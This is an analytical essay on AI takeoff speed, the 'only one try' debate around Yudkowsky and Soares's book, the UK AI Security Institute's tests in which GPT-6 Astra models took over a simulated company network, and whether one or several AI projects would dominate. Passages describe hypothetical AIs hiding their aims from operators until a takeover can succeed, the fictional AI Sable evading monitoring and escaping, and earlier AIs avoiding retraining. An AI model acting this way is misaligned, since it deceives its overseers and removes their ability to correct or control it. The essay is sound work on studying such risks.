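An earlier arrival date also tends to mean a shorter takeoff. If AGI is easier to build than Davidson assumed, the gap between the 20 percent and 100 percent levels is probably smaller too. When he lowered the training requirement by a factor of 100,000, his estimated probability of a takeoff shorter than three years rose from about 50 to about 70 percent. His three-year estimate therefore depends on how hard he thought in 2023 that AGI would be to build.

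### Capability, deployment and public notice

Davidson expected AI's effects on the economy to lag behind its abilities. He thought that if developers aligned AGI, companies might need about ten years to deploy it across nearly the whole economy, even if the abilities had arrived in about three. If developers failed to align it, the effects could come more suddenly than the abilities, when AI systems realised that together they could overpower people.

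Progress can therefore be continuous in a laboratory and still jump in the outside world. A company might train ten models, each slightly better than the last, and release only the first and the tenth. Its customers would then see all the small improvements as one large one. The public might notice nothing until somebody used the tenth model for something spectacular. In a real example of capability preceding release, OpenAI announced before releasing Astra that it could not rule out that the model had reached the "Critical" level for cyberattacks, the highest in its safety framework.

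A small step in ability can also greatly expand what a system is useful for. Martin and Eth imagine a language model whose accuracy on some test rises from 99 to 99.9 percent, in line with the existing trend, when its developers use ten times the computing power. The earlier version can do little more than write news articles, but the later one can plan a year ahead and run a company. The model's economic value would jump enormously without any jump in its test accuracy.

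Yudkowsky made a similar argument in a discussion with Christiano in 2021. He accepted that every development is continuous in some respect. An hour before the first nuclear reactor went critical, for example, it was almost critical. But he denied that smaller versions must come before large events. Before the attacks of September 11, 2001, which killed about 3,000 people, nobody had to fly a small plane into a building and kill a hundred. He would not have been surprised if a smaller attack had come first, but he thought the world would still have responded very differently to the two.

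Yudkowsky applied the argument to deception. An AI that could hide 95 percent of the meaning of its actions from its operators would have reason to wait, since they might catch it, while one that could hide everything could act. The second AI might be only slightly more capable and appear only two hours later, but the operators would see good behaviour followed by a catastrophe.

Christiano replies to such arguments that developers are trying to make AI useful, and that progress tends to be smooth in whatever people deliberately improve. If a slightly worse version of a valuable system can make money, somebody will probably sell it first. This is a good reason to expect smooth progress in coding or medical advice, but a much weaker reason to expect an early warning of deception, because developers are not trying to sell deception and a deceptive system would have reason to hide it.

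### The UK AI Security Institute's test of December 2026

A recent test of hacking ability shows how hard it can be to tell whether capability has jumped. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests AI models on simulated company networks, the hardest of which is Zero Energy. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol never took over the network, while its successors GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra did so in every completed run. Neither successor had human help, and AISI had not planted a way in.

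AISI spent five months building a test network and expected it to stay difficult for much longer than it did. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 out of 11 completed runs and GPT-6.2 Astra in 12 out of 12. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives median times of 42.6 hours and 15.4 hours, respectively.

A model's pass rate can rise steeply enough to look like a jump, from no successes to all successes, while its ability rises smoothly. This can happen because an attack that fails at the last step counts the same as one that fails at the first. If an attack has 32 steps, the model has the same chance of completing each one, and a single failure ends the run, then the chance of completing the whole attack is the chance for one step raised to the 32nd power.

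| Chance of completing each step | Chance of completing all 32 |
|---|---|
| 90% | 3% |
| 95% | 19% |
| 99% | 72% |
| 99.9% | 97% |

A model at the 90 percent level would usually fail ten runs in a row, while one at the 99.9 percent level would usually pass all ten. Real attacks are less clear-cut because a model can go back and try something else. Even so, scores on any test with one long task and no partial credit will tend to show this steep rise in the middle.

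Results on The Last Ones, an easier network that takes 32 steps, show the difference partial credit makes. AISI found in April that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, which raised the record for complete attacks from zero to three in ten attempts. The record for average steps completed rose from 16, set by Claude Opus 4.6, to 22.

GPT-5.6 Sol was also fairly capable before its successors arrived. It nearly completes The Last Ones, according to The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that, according to AISI, Sol might have taken over Zero Energy too with more time, a larger token budget, or different instructions. In other work, AISI has found that raising an agent's compute limit changes both its measured ability and how fast the best models appear to be improving.

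Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports other tests of Sol and GPT-6 Astra, which show large gains but nothing close to a jump from no success to complete success. The success rate rose from 14 to 63 percent on easy challenges, from 15 to 30 percent on medium ones and from 17 to 39 percent on hard ones. Neither model solved any challenge in the hardest category.

Some evidence points to a new kind of ability. Both Astra models formed hypotheses about the network, ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had never seen models do in its simulated networks. If Sol could not do this at all, something more than reliability had changed, though pass rates alone cannot show whether that is so.

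Measuring the advance in years would require an earlier trend on the same test, and Zero Energy has none because AISI had never used it before. AISI does have a trend for the length of hacking tasks that models can complete on their own. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that AISI estimated a doubling time of eight months in November 2025 and 4.7 months in February 2026, and that later models exceeded even the faster trend. A model that could handle tasks four times as long as its predecessor's would represent 16 months of progress on the first estimate and about nine on the second. As with the Great Eastern, allowing for the trend's acceleration makes the jump smaller.

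The test conditions also limit what the results show about attacks on real companies. AISI had switched off the safeguards that OpenAI applies in public use. The network had automated defences but no security team watching for intruders, no cloud systems and no real users. A setup mistake gave the models more initial access than AISI intended, roughly as if an attacker already had a foothold, though they still had no login credentials. According to Thesis9, AISI regards the results as a minimum for what the models can do.

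The tested model could not break into a network like this one, but within a few months its successor could take it over for $168 in a typical run. A company with such a network would have experienced a sudden change in its security, whether or not the underlying hacking ability jumped.

### What small steps and long durations offer safety work

Safety researchers learn mostly from existing systems and have to hope that the lessons will hold for the next one. They are more likely to hold when capability grows in small steps. If a new model is only slightly more capable than the last, a method that caught the old one deceiving its operators has a fair chance of working again, and if it has begun to fail, researchers may notice before it fails completely. After a large jump, they may face behaviour that no earlier system showed.

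A longer takeoff gives researchers more time to learn from each step. A team that needs three months to study each doubling of capability can keep up until month 21 of the 24-month takeoff. The next doubling takes only six weeks, and from then on each new generation arrives before the team has finished studying the previous one, even though the steps are no larger than before.

In the fifteen-year takeoff, the same team encounters one system that is five years of progress ahead of anything it has studied, and the team's methods may well fail on that system. If people can recover from the first failure, the team then has fifteen years to find out why it happened.

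## Whether "only one try" requires speed, a jump or a single AI

If the first serious failure is a successful AI takeover, people won't get fifteen years to find out why it happened. This worry is central to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky founded. *If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, another semi-outsider review* quotes their full thesis that everyone on Earth will die if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current techniques and understanding. In the autumn of 2025, reviewers disagreed about whether this thesis assumes a fast takeoff.

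The disputed part of the argument makes four claims:

- A misaligned superintelligence could take over the world.
- People could not undo the takeover.
- Developers therefore have to succeed the first time they run an AI that could take over.
- What they learn from weaker AIs will not be enough for them to succeed.

The conclusion depends on the last claim, because people sometimes do succeed at a hard task on the first attempt.

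### Collier's objection and Harms's reply

In her Asterisk review *More Was Possible* (2025), Clara Collier objected to the book's statement that "Humanity only gets one shot at the real test." She thought it assumed that today's AIs are too different from superintelligence for anyone to learn from them, which in turn assumed a fast takeoff. If progress is slow and continuous, or even fairly fast and continuous, she wrote, people will have more than one shot. She added that Yudkowsky had once expected AI to go from the level of a village idiot to that of Einstein in almost no time, but that it had spent plenty of time in between.

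Collier defined fast takeoff as progress that goes "rapidly and sharply" from below human level to above it, a definition that combines a short duration with a jump. She thought fast progress would still allow several attempts if it was continuous, so her objection was really about jumps. An earlier version of the review had said that everything in the book depended on an intelligence explosion, which need not involve a jump.

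Max Harms, who works at MIRI, replied in *Contra Collier on IABIED* (2025) that an intelligence explosion is at least somewhat likely, but that the book's argument doesn't need one. In the book's fictional takeover, an AI called Sable cannot improve itself much until it has disempowered humanity, and Harms says Yudkowsky and Soares wrote it that way on purpose. He also denies that an explosion has to break with earlier trends, since *AI 2027* forecast one by extending them. He doesn't think the danger requires a single AI either, because several could take off in parallel, and the book mentions an alternative story in which thousands of superhuman AIs wait until they could win.

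Harms compares the situation to discovering a killer asteroid so late that there is time for only one attempt to deflect it. Engineers already know a lot about spacecraft, and all of it is useful, but they still have only one attempt because a miss would kill everyone. Collier was therefore wrong to think that having one shot means having nothing to learn from beforehand. Harms agrees that slow progress would help, because people could learn from the failures of weaker AIs. But he counts those failures as attempts at an easier problem, which don't give anyone a second attempt at the hard one.

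Harms is right about this step. If an AI could take over and nobody could undo the takeover, developers have to succeed the first time, whether the takeoff lasts two years or fifteen and whether or not capability jumps.

"Only one try" is still slightly misleading, because a success doesn't end the danger. As a commenter on another review put it, a company that aligns one such AI has to align its smarter successor the next year, and a single failure is final. The chance of surviving after the first critical try depends heavily on how much developers learn between one system and the next. If each generation has a 5 percent chance of failing, the chance of surviving ten generations is about 60 percent, and of surviving twenty about 36 percent. If the risk starts at 5 percent but developers learn enough from each success to halve it for the next generation, the chance of surviving stays at about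 90 percent however many generations follow.

### Whether an AI could take over, and whether it would have to be alone

In the comments on Harms's post, Collier replied that she doubted every misaligned superintelligence could take over the world, because success also depends on the state of the world. She expected a wide range of ability levels at which AIs would outperform human experts but could not defeat humanity by themselves. For example, biologists had told her that the bioengineering in takeover stories would need many slow experiments, however intelligent the designer was.

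Harms had avoided this problem by defining the dangerous system as one capable of taking over. That makes the first claim true by definition, but it leaves open when such a system will exist. That depends on how powerful AI is compared with everyone who might resist it. A longer takeoff could delay the system's arrival if people used the time to strengthen their defences, or bring it forward if they used the time to put AI in charge of armies and power grids.

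The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's *On "first critical tries" in AI alignment* (2024) dates the first critical try to the moment when AI first has a decisive strategic advantage over humanity. He thinks this could happen in four ways, only one of which requires a single AI. One AI might be able to take over alone, or a group might be able to do it by coordinating. AIs that didn't coordinate might still disempower everyone if they all sought power within a short period, or if they did so over a longer period and people failed to correct them in time.

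Carlsmith thinks people should try to prevent any one AI from being able to take over, and that this may be possible if the rest of the world stays strong enough. But the rest of the world will probably need other AIs for its defence. A superintelligent hacker, for instance, may be impossible to stop without a superintelligent defender. If the attacking and defending AIs ever cooperated, they could take over together. Having many AIs gives some protection, since more of them would have to turn against people, but there would still be a first critical try.

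The number of AIs is also separate from the number of leaders. One dominant company could run thousands of AIs, and a single AI could escape and defeat everyone even in a race between five evenly matched companies.

### Collier's narrower claim

Collier conceded that she should have distinguished more carefully between FOOM, an intelligence explosion, a fast takeoff and a discontinuity, and that she had chosen "the most extreme formulation," which was not accurate. She still argued, more narrowly, that the book needs a radical discontinuity between the first AGI and earlier systems to show that doom is certain. She would have agreed with a book that said there was an unacceptably high chance of everyone dying. She thought people might be fine because progress would be gradual, but she did not claim that they definitely would be.

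Her main evidence was the story of Sable, an AI whose developers leave it thinking for sixteen hours overnight on 200,000 chips, with a new method that lets it use far more computing power at once. It begins to think in a way their monitoring tools cannot follow and works out how to escape. Collier read this as an AI waking up with completely new abilities.

A commenter disagreed, pointing out that earlier AIs in the book had already thought about how to avoid retraining. Sable was only the first clever enough to succeed, and some AI has to be first in any continuous story. The commenter also thought the technical advances behind Sable were no larger than those between real generations of OpenAI's models. Another commenter thought Collier was basically right that Sable's abilities jump and that the jump breaks the monitoring. But a change that scrambled Sable's reasoning without making it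 more capable could have broken the monitoring too.

It is hard to tell whether Sable's progress counts as a jump, because the story gives no earlier trend to compare it with. Still, the story is a poor illustration of gradual progress. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, thought a real company would probably have increased the computing power in stages, though he expected a careless company to do badly even then.

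The argument that failure is certain does not need a jump. If alignment were so difficult that no realistic amount of practice would be enough, failure would be certain however smooth the progress. A jump would make the case easier, because it would explain why the practice didn't help. Without one, Yudkowsky and Soares have to show that alignment is that difficult. In a later comment on the same post, Harms agreed that the book does not prove that building superintelligence would certainly kill everyone. He said that nobody can easily predict how good alignment research will be by the time someone builds superintelligence.

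### A critical try and an uninformed try

Christiano had already identified the main confusion. *What the discontinuity is, if not FOOM?*, a forum post that collects reviewers' objections to the book, includes his complaint that Yudkowsky often mixes up two claims: that people have to get alignment right on the first critical try, and that they can't learn anything about alignment from experiments and failures before that try. Christiano accepts the first and rejects the second.

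The Moon landing, one of Carlsmith's examples, was a critical try but not an uninformed one. The astronauts had to succeed on their first landing, but engineers had already tested much of what they needed in less dangerous conditions. Carlsmith also points out that a critical try need not be risky. Drinking from a new bottle of water is a critical try at not being poisoned, but hardly anyone worries about it.

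Some of Yudkowsky's defenders say he never held the more extreme view. According to a commenter on Shlegeris's review, Yudkowsky's position is closer to "you can't learn enough" than to "you can't learn anything." Harms likewise imagines Yudkowsky saying that today's alignment work is insufficient, not irrelevant. This fits *AGI Ruin* (2022), where Yudkowsky wrote that none of the difficulties he listed would be impossible for human scientists to solve with a hundred years and unlimited retries.

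This version of the argument is more plausible than the one Collier attacked, but harder to prove. One could argue that people can learn nothing because superintelligence will be completely unlike earlier AI. Showing that they can't learn enough requires estimating how difficult the problem is and how much they will learn, which depends on both the duration of the takeoff and the size of the steps. Christiano's distinction would still hold in a very fast takeoff, but his optimism about learning might not, and by November 2026 he expected very rapid progress.

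### How different the world will be

In *I enjoyed most of IABIED* (2025), Shlegeris complains that the book switches between two versions of the claim in its title. He largely accepts the narrower one, that everyone would die if someone built superintelligence with today's techniques in a world like today's. But the book often states or implies the claim without those limits, which he thinks requires assuming either that the world will still look much like today's when someone builds superintelligence or that the differences won't matter.

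Shlegeris thinks Yudkowsky and Soares rely on the claim that the differences won't matter but barely defend it. Superintelligence might be decades away. Fairly powerful AI might exist for a long time first, and researchers might have far more experience of AIs taking harmful actions nobody intended. A late arrival date could produce some of these changes even with a very short takeoff, but experience with AIs at or above human level requires a longer takeoff.

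The changes AI brings may not make the world safer. A commenter thought that the economic momentum from the spread of powerful AI would make it harder for governments to stop when the really dangerous systems came. Shlegeris's point doesn't require the changes to be good on balance, because changes that could greatly affect the outcome in either direction are a reason to be less certain about it.

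### MacAskill and his critics

The philosopher William MacAskill made a similar objection but emphasized help from AI more. He thought the book skipped the crucial period between roughly human-level AI and strong superintelligence. During that period, people could use AIs a little below human level to help align human-level ones, use those to help align slightly better ones, and so on. At each stage, people would have AI help and would only have to deal with a system somewhat more capable than the last.

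MacAskill allowed for a fast takeoff. He thought AI might go from automating AI research to superintelligence within months or years, and Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, which he co-wrote, warns that there won't be time for slow trial and error. But he considered a large, sudden leap in capability unlikely. In a chain like his, such a leap could leave the assistants facing a system far beyond anything they had helped to align.

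Fast AI assistants can partly make up for a short takeoff. In the 24-month takeoff described earlier, a team that needed three months to study each doubling of capability fell behind after month 21. If AI assistants let the team work ten times as fast, it could keep up for three more doublings, until the middle of the last month. The extra time helps little if the assistants are mistaken or dishonest about what they find.

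A member of MIRI's staff replied to MacAskill with the example of a government that thinks its general can't stage a coup because it gives him only one new soldier a day. Growing the army slowly doesn't help much, because the general's loyalty while he is weak is little evidence of what he will do once he is strong enough to win. MIRI's staff also doubted that the AI assistants would be useful. They expected any AI clever enough to solve the problem to be clever enough to subvert the work, and a weaker one to be stumped or confidently wrong.

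MacAskill asked how anyone could be so confident that all of this work, including work by AIs, would be insufficient. He put the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 1 to 10 percent and wanted society to be able to slow AI development if necessary. The example of the general shows that smooth growth does not guarantee safety, but it can't support near-certainty of failure. Most generals with enough soldiers to stage a coup never do, and governments can often learn from the ones who try and fail.

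### Whether dangerous AIs would reveal themselves early

The remaining disagreement is largely about whether AIs that can't yet take over will behave enough like AIs that can. Yudkowsky and Soares call the period when failure is survivable "Before" and the period when it isn't "After." In their book's online supplement, they compare testing AI in the Before period to making a colleague the pretend dictator of a town to see whether he should rule the country. He may behave well in the town only because the residents can still remove him.

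Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who works on AI safety at OpenAI, rejected this sharp division in *A non-review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). He expects many generations of AI, each with a little more ability and responsibility than the last. If they had harmful aims, he thinks people would see larger and larger failures long before one could kill everyone. He finds it unlikely that AIs would hide their aims perfectly when they are not perfect at anything else. But he doesn't conclude that people will be safe, because they might have "many shots" and miss them all.

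Yudkowsky replied that lessons from Before still have to hold in After, even if the move between them is continuous. He complained that readers kept mistaking this point for a claim about hard takeoff or a single dominant AI. He means a change in what an AI can gain by turning against people, which can be abrupt even if capability grows smoothly.

Another commenter imagined an AI whose chance of a successful takeover rises by one percentage point a day, and which will act once it believes the chance has reached 23 percent. Its developers see nothing wrong for 22 days, and on day 23 it tries to take over. If they could trick it into overestimating its chances by five points, it would act on day 18, when its real chance would be 18 percent, and they would probably catch it. The commenter was unsure what the developers could do after that to make the AI safe beyond day 23.

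Barak's expectation of visible failures is most likely to hold if AIs act before they can hide their aims. Suppose that, on some scale of capability, AIs can reliably hide their aims from level 60 and can take over from level 100. Researchers would see natural examples of scheming only below level 60, but their methods would have to work at level 100. Slower progress would give them more time to develop those methods but no better examples, unless they found a way to make an AI reveal its aims. If AIs could reliably hide their aims only from level 120, researchers would have a good chance of seeing failed takeover attempts before a successful one.

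Speed also affects whether people get more than one try. Kokotajlo commented that he expects progress to be fairly continuous but very fast. He therefore doesn't expect an AI to seize its company's data centre and get caught before another AI takes over the world. If such incidents happened repeatedly first, he said, people would have several chances to learn how to control AIs that powerful.

Barak asked what evidence from current AIs would change Yudkowsky's expectations. One commenter wanted to see AIs that almost never failed safety tests on tasks within their abilities. Another warned that this result could be misleading, because companies might train away visible misbehaviour without removing its cause. An AI with good aims and one that had learned to hide bad aims could then get the same results.

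## Takeoff speed and the number of leading projects

Knowing the speed of a takeoff isn't enough to predict whether power will end up concentrated. That also depends on how far apart the projects are and whether that distance changes. Many people overlook these factors when they expect a fast takeoff to leave one project far ahead of everyone else and a slow one to leave several projects of similar strength.

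### Bostrom's inference

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom compares the length of the takeoff with the gap between the leading project and the next one. If a takeoff lasts hours, days or weeks, the first project will almost certainly finish before any other begins. If it lasts many years or decades, several projects will probably take off at the same time, and none may ever get far enough ahead to dominate. For takeoffs of intermediate length, he thinks either outcome is possible.

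Bostrom estimated the gap between leading projects from six technologies that the United States and the Soviet Union raced to build. The slower country trailed by about 49 months on the fission bomb, 36 on the fusion bomb, 4 on satellites, 1 on human spaceflight, 4 on intercontinental missiles, and 60 on missiles carrying several separately aimed warheads. These lags are all longer than a fast takeoff and shorter than a slow one.

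Followers can narrow a gap by copying the leader, hiring its staff or spying on it. Bostrom warns that these methods may stop helping a laboratory that falls too far behind, because it may not be able to use what the leader has discovered. If the leader were an AI whose parts all shared its aims, followers would also have no disgruntled employees to buy secrets from.

The same delay leaves a follower further behind in a faster takeoff. Suppose progress through the takeoff is even and a follower is six months behind the leader. In a one-year takeoff, the follower is halfway through when the leader finishes. In a ten-year takeoff, it is 95% of the way through. In a one-week takeoff, it doesn't start until almost six months after the leader finishes.

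The calculation's main assumption is that the lag stays at six months however long the takeoff lasts. But a longer takeoff gives the follower more time to copy the leader, and it also gives the leader more time to buy up chips and use its own AI for research. The calculation also assumes that both projects take the same time from start to finish, progress at an even pace, and don't sabotage each other. Finally, it treats distance along the path to superintelligence as a measure of power, but a lead of a twentieth of the way could be decisive if it included the ability to disable every rival's computers.

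Bostrom drops the assumption of even progress. In his example, a takeoff lasts one year and the leader is six months ahead. The AI takes nine months to reach the crossover point, where it contributes more to its own improvement than everyone else does, and three more months to reach strong superintelligence. When the leader finishes, the follower is still three months short of the crossover point. Bostrom concludes that the leader would have a decisive strategic advantage, even though both projects were taking off at the same time.

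The same thing could happen in a much longer takeoff. If progress were slow for nine and a half years and then very rapid for six months, a project six months behind the leader would enter the rapid period just as the leader finished it. Although its delay would be only a twentieth of the whole takeoff, it would still have most of the capability gain ahead of it.

In *Superintelligence 7*, a reading-group discussion of Bostrom's chapter, Grace (2014) pointed out that most of the leader's improvement before the crossover comes from the rest of the world, which is therefore probably improving about as fast. In the same discussion, Christiano agreed that a project whose capability rose very fast could gain a decisive strategic advantage, particularly if most of the world did not expect it. Otherwise, he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional. He noted that a project with a billion-dollar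 budget could become 10,000 times as productive and still account for only a modest fraction of world output. He also thought an economically dominant firm would be more likely to have its assets seized by force than to seize other people's.

### A slow takeoff with one winner

In 2019, Kokotajlo argued that one project could gain a decisive strategic advantage even in the kind of future Christiano expected, one like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times as fast. He put the chance of this at 30 percent or more.

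Kokotajlo claimed that over the last three centuries, a country 30 years ahead of everyone else could sometimes have conquered the world. He imagined the Germany of 1939 fighting the whole world of 1910. If history runs 10 to 100 times as fast, a lead of between three years and about four months should be enough. Technology companies sometimes have leads of that size, and Kokotajlo thought an AI project could keep one by guarding its secrets for a few years. Britain failed to keep its industrial technology at home because spies and entrepreneurs smuggled out the blueprints, but Britain had to protect a whole economy for decades. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still needed four more years to build a bomb.

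Kokotajlo also answered the objection that a single project would have to innovate faster than the rest of the world combined. In his model, each project discovers ideas and either publishes or hoards them. Every project can use its own secret ideas and all the public ones. The project with the most secret ideas can therefore use the most ideas in total, even if its rivals together discover far more, and its hoard grows fastest.

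Christiano replied that a project would fall behind if it kept everything to itself, because it would need chips, energy and other firms' private technology, and could get these only by trading. Kokotajlo thought this argument had some merit, but suggested that a government could tax a booming economy to pay for a secretive project.

Kokotajlo later found a more basic mistake, which he explains in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (DSA stands for decisive strategic advantage). He had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. Suppose a typical project gains ten ideas a year. A leader with 30 secret ideas is then three years ahead, and a decisive 30-year lead would require 300. If the pace rises tenfold, a three-year lead becomes decisive, but it now requires 300 ideas, and the leader's 30 put it less than four months ahead. Kokotajlo concluded that keeping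 a three-year lead throughout such a takeoff would be almost as hard as stretching a three-year lead to 30 years during the twentieth century.

How much the lead shrinks depends on where the leader's ideas come from. If every project shares nothing, the projects are like two identical cars accelerating up a highway ramp three seconds apart. The distance between them grows, but the gap in time stays at three seconds. If 90 percent of the leader's new ideas are public, it is as if a strong wind were pushing both cars. The distance still grows slightly, but the gap in time shrinks greatly.

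Kokotajlo decided that his original argument was wrong and that the corrected version supported nearly the opposite conclusion. The more widely a takeoff is spread among projects, the harder it is for any of them to stay far ahead. But he still believed that a short lead could be decisive and that such leads were reasonably common. He thought a company would probably win if it did 30 percent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years. In his view, the company wouldn't have to fight a war against its own government, since it might take control of it through lobbying and activism.

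A slow takeoff could therefore still have one winner, but a head start alone is not a good reason to expect one. The leader also has to produce a large share of the progress itself or keep rivals from using what it knows. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the AI Futures Project's proposal to slow AI development also calls for spreading power across more companies and countries. That extra measure would be unnecessary if slowing down were enough to produce several winners.

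In a 2021 comparison of AI takeover stories, Sam Clarke and Sammy Martin consider what a one-year lead would mean if technology advanced a hundred times as fast as it does today. If rivals still took as long as they do now to copy, steal or reinvent a technology, a one-year lead would be no harder to get but would be worth a hundred years of today's progress, so a single winner would be likely. If copying, spying and everything else in society also sped up a hundredfold, a one-year lead would be as hard to get as a hundred-year lead is today, and a single winner would be no more likely than it is now.

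They expect something in between. AI will probably speed up AI research more than it speeds up the spread of new technology, which depends on people and institutions. A faster takeoff should therefore make a single winner more likely, though how much more is very uncertain. This improves on Bostrom's inference because it is based on the speed of research relative to copying, and both can speed up together.

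They were also unsure how large an advantage a winner would need. In economic terms, one project might have to control a substantial fraction of the world's output or computing power. But much less might be enough, since Hitler commanded almost no resources in 1920 and controlled much of Europe twenty years later.

### A fast takeoff with several winners

Several projects could go through even a fast takeoff in parallel if they started close enough together. In the 24-month takeoff described earlier, each doubling of capability takes half as long as the one before. Suppose a leader and a follower both progress this way from a capability of 1. The table shows the follower's capability when the leader reaches 1,000.

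| Follower's lag | Follower's capability | Leader's advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Six months | 4 | 250-fold |
| One month | 23 | 43-fold |
| One week | 94 | 11-fold |
| One day | 420 | 2.4-fold |

The takeoff is equally fast in every row. The follower six months behind has barely begun, while the one a day behind will reach the leader's current level in a day, unless the leader can stop it before then.

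Projects are unlikely to finish within days of each other by chance. Bostrom expected that some projects would always have better staff or luck, and he thought a rival might need many months to switch to a superior method even if it could watch the leader closely. Something would have to keep the projects that close, such as open publication, repeated theft of the leader's models, or an agreement to share results.

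In "Flash economy," a story by the AI researcher Andrew Critch, several AI systems become superintelligent within months after a breakthrough, and groups of them agree to divide the Earth and the space above it into cone-shaped sectors. Clarke and Martin note that the story depends on somebody quickly leaking or sharing the breakthrough, because otherwise one group could monopolise it.

Seven AI takeover stories differ in whether AI capability jumps or grows gradually, and in whether one AI system takes over or many do. Each of the four combinations appears in at least one story.

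| | One AI system | Many AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| **Sudden jump** | "Brain in a box," in which one AI becomes superintelligent in a world much like today's | Critch's "Flash economy" |
| **No sudden jump** | Kokotajlo's scenario of 2019 | Three stories by Christiano and Critch's "Production Web," in which AIs gradually spread through the economy until people lose control |

Clarke and Martin use "fast" for a sudden jump over a very short period, so their table does not separate duration from continuity. The table also shows only that people have imagined each combination, not how likely any of them is.

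A fast takeoff can also leave a few projects close together while the rest fall far behind. Inference Magazine's *AI 2027*, a review of the scenario of that name, describes AI research reaching 50 times its current pace by September 2027 while the United States and China race each other. A two-month lead would then be worth more than eight years of progress at the current pace. Alexander (2025), in *My takeaways from AI 2027*, concludes that in a one-year takeoff, open-source models would lag too far behind to check the leading systems. Two well-funded projects might still be close enough to check each other.

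Millidge (2026), in *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism*, expects several winners for three main reasons: extra intelligence brings diminishing returns, physical limits slow the expansion of hardware, and competitors are close together. The first two would also make takeoff slower, but the third favours several winners at any speed, as long as competitors stay close.

### Counting states, companies, AIs or goals

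People who predict "one winner" sometimes count different things. Bostrom mostly counts projects, while Clarke and Martin count AI systems. Suppose three companies in two countries each run a million copies of their own model, and all three models happen to have learned the same aims. There are two states, three companies, three million AIs and one set of goals. The states and companies might keep each other in check for years, but the AIs could all be on the same side if they turned against people.

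Kokotajlo and Christiano disagreed less once they specified what kind of group they meant. Christiano accepted that a major country could get far enough ahead to win a war easily, and that this would take less time as progress sped up, but he had doubts about smaller groups such as companies. Kokotajlo was imagining a company that had gained control of a country, usually after AIs had gained control of the company.

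The number of leaders can also fall by agreement. Bostrom calls a world with a single decision-making agency at the highest level a "singleton." It could be a tyranny or a dominant AI, but also a democracy or a set of global rules with effective enforcement. In *AI 2027*, the American and Chinese AIs together design a new AI to enforce a treaty between them, which leaves the world with something close to a singleton.

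Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, thinks the similarity of AIs matters more than the speed or continuity of takeoff. He calls a takeoff "homogeneous" if the AIs in use are very similar, especially in how well aligned they are. He expects a homogeneous takeoff because training an advanced AI costs far more than running it. Whoever trains the first one can afford to run many copies, and most other organisations will find it cheaper to license it than to train their own. Those that train their own will probably copy the method that worked, since a failed training run would be very expensive. Developers will then use these AIs to help build their successors, which are likely to inherit similar aims.

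If Hubinger is right, either nearly all advanced AIs will be aligned or nearly all will be misaligned. People could not count on good AIs to restrain bad ones, no matter how many companies were building AI. The first advanced system would be decisive even in a takeoff that was slow, continuous and spread among many projects, because most later systems would share its faults. Hubinger also expects fewer early warnings of deception, since AIs with the same hidden aims would find it easier to wait and act together.

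A commenter doubted that similar training methods would produce similar alignment, because developers adapt models to different tasks using different data. Hubinger replied that once a model is general enough, this extra training mostly specifies which task to do and doesn't change the model's underlying aims. The commenter also pointed out that people are built alike and still fail to cooperate, and that even identical AIs could come into conflict if each cared most about itself.

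Another objection is that in a long takeoff, people may discover what is wrong with the first system and build the next one differently. AIs would then be alike at any given time but not from one year to the next. Hubinger, however, feared that organisations would keep copying one another even after safety problems were discovered. Similarity between AIs can therefore make the first system decisive even in a slow takeoff, but only if its faults stay hidden or nobody acts on them.

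### Whether one AGI or several is safer

In *The Polarity Problem*, the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively conclude that several AGIs would be safer than one. By "AGI" they mean something narrower than usual, an AI that plans strategically, seeks power and can improve itself. Suppose each such AGI has a 10 percent chance of being aligned. If one defeats all the others, there is a 10 percent chance that the winner is aligned. If a large number survive, about a tenth will be aligned and can act as humanity's advocates. People might also have some influence by joining a coalition, as small states do in international politics.

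The example depends on the AGIs' alignment being largely independent. If each of ten AGIs independently has a 10 percent chance of being aligned, the chance that at least one is aligned is about 65 percent. If all ten are alike, as Hubinger expects, the chance is still 10 percent. A commenter made a similar objection to the paper, arguing that exactly one friendly AGI in ten is unlikely because alignment will tend to either succeed or fail broadly.

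A few aligned AGIs would help only if they could protect people from the rest. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein acknowledge that humanity could become a "civilian casualty" of long wars between AGIs, and that it may be safer to gamble once on a single AGI if such wars are likely enough. *Multipolar AI is Underrated*, which argues for having several powers, also lists the danger that many actors would gain access to AI-enhanced biotechnology and sophisticated cyberattacks.

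Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's formal models address a different question, namely how likely it is that only one AGI survives. The simplest has a leader that attacks and a follower that defends. Both go through a takeoff, which here ends when an AGI is free to pursue its own goals and able to carry out an attack or a defence, possibly before it is superintelligent. The leader can strike after its takeoff time plus the time it needs to attack. The follower is safe after the lag, plus its own takeoff time, plus the time it needs to defend itself. The leader therefore wins if

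takeoff time + attack time < lag + takeoff time + defence time

Takeoff time appears on both sides, so it cancels:

attack time < lag + defence time

In this model, the length of the takeoff does not affect the number of survivors. If the lag averages 60 days, and an attack takes about 6 days and a defence about 3, a single survivor is almost certain. If the lag averages 15 days and an attack takes about 30, with the same defence time, the chance of a single survivor is about 0.3 percent.

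The result depends on strong assumptions. There are only two AGIs, their roles are fixed, and each acts as soon as it can. Both know which of them is ahead. They interact once, neither knows what the other has chosen to do, and they cannot bargain. An attack succeeds if and only if the target has not completed its defence. The two takeoffs also have to be equally long, or the takeoff times would not cancel.

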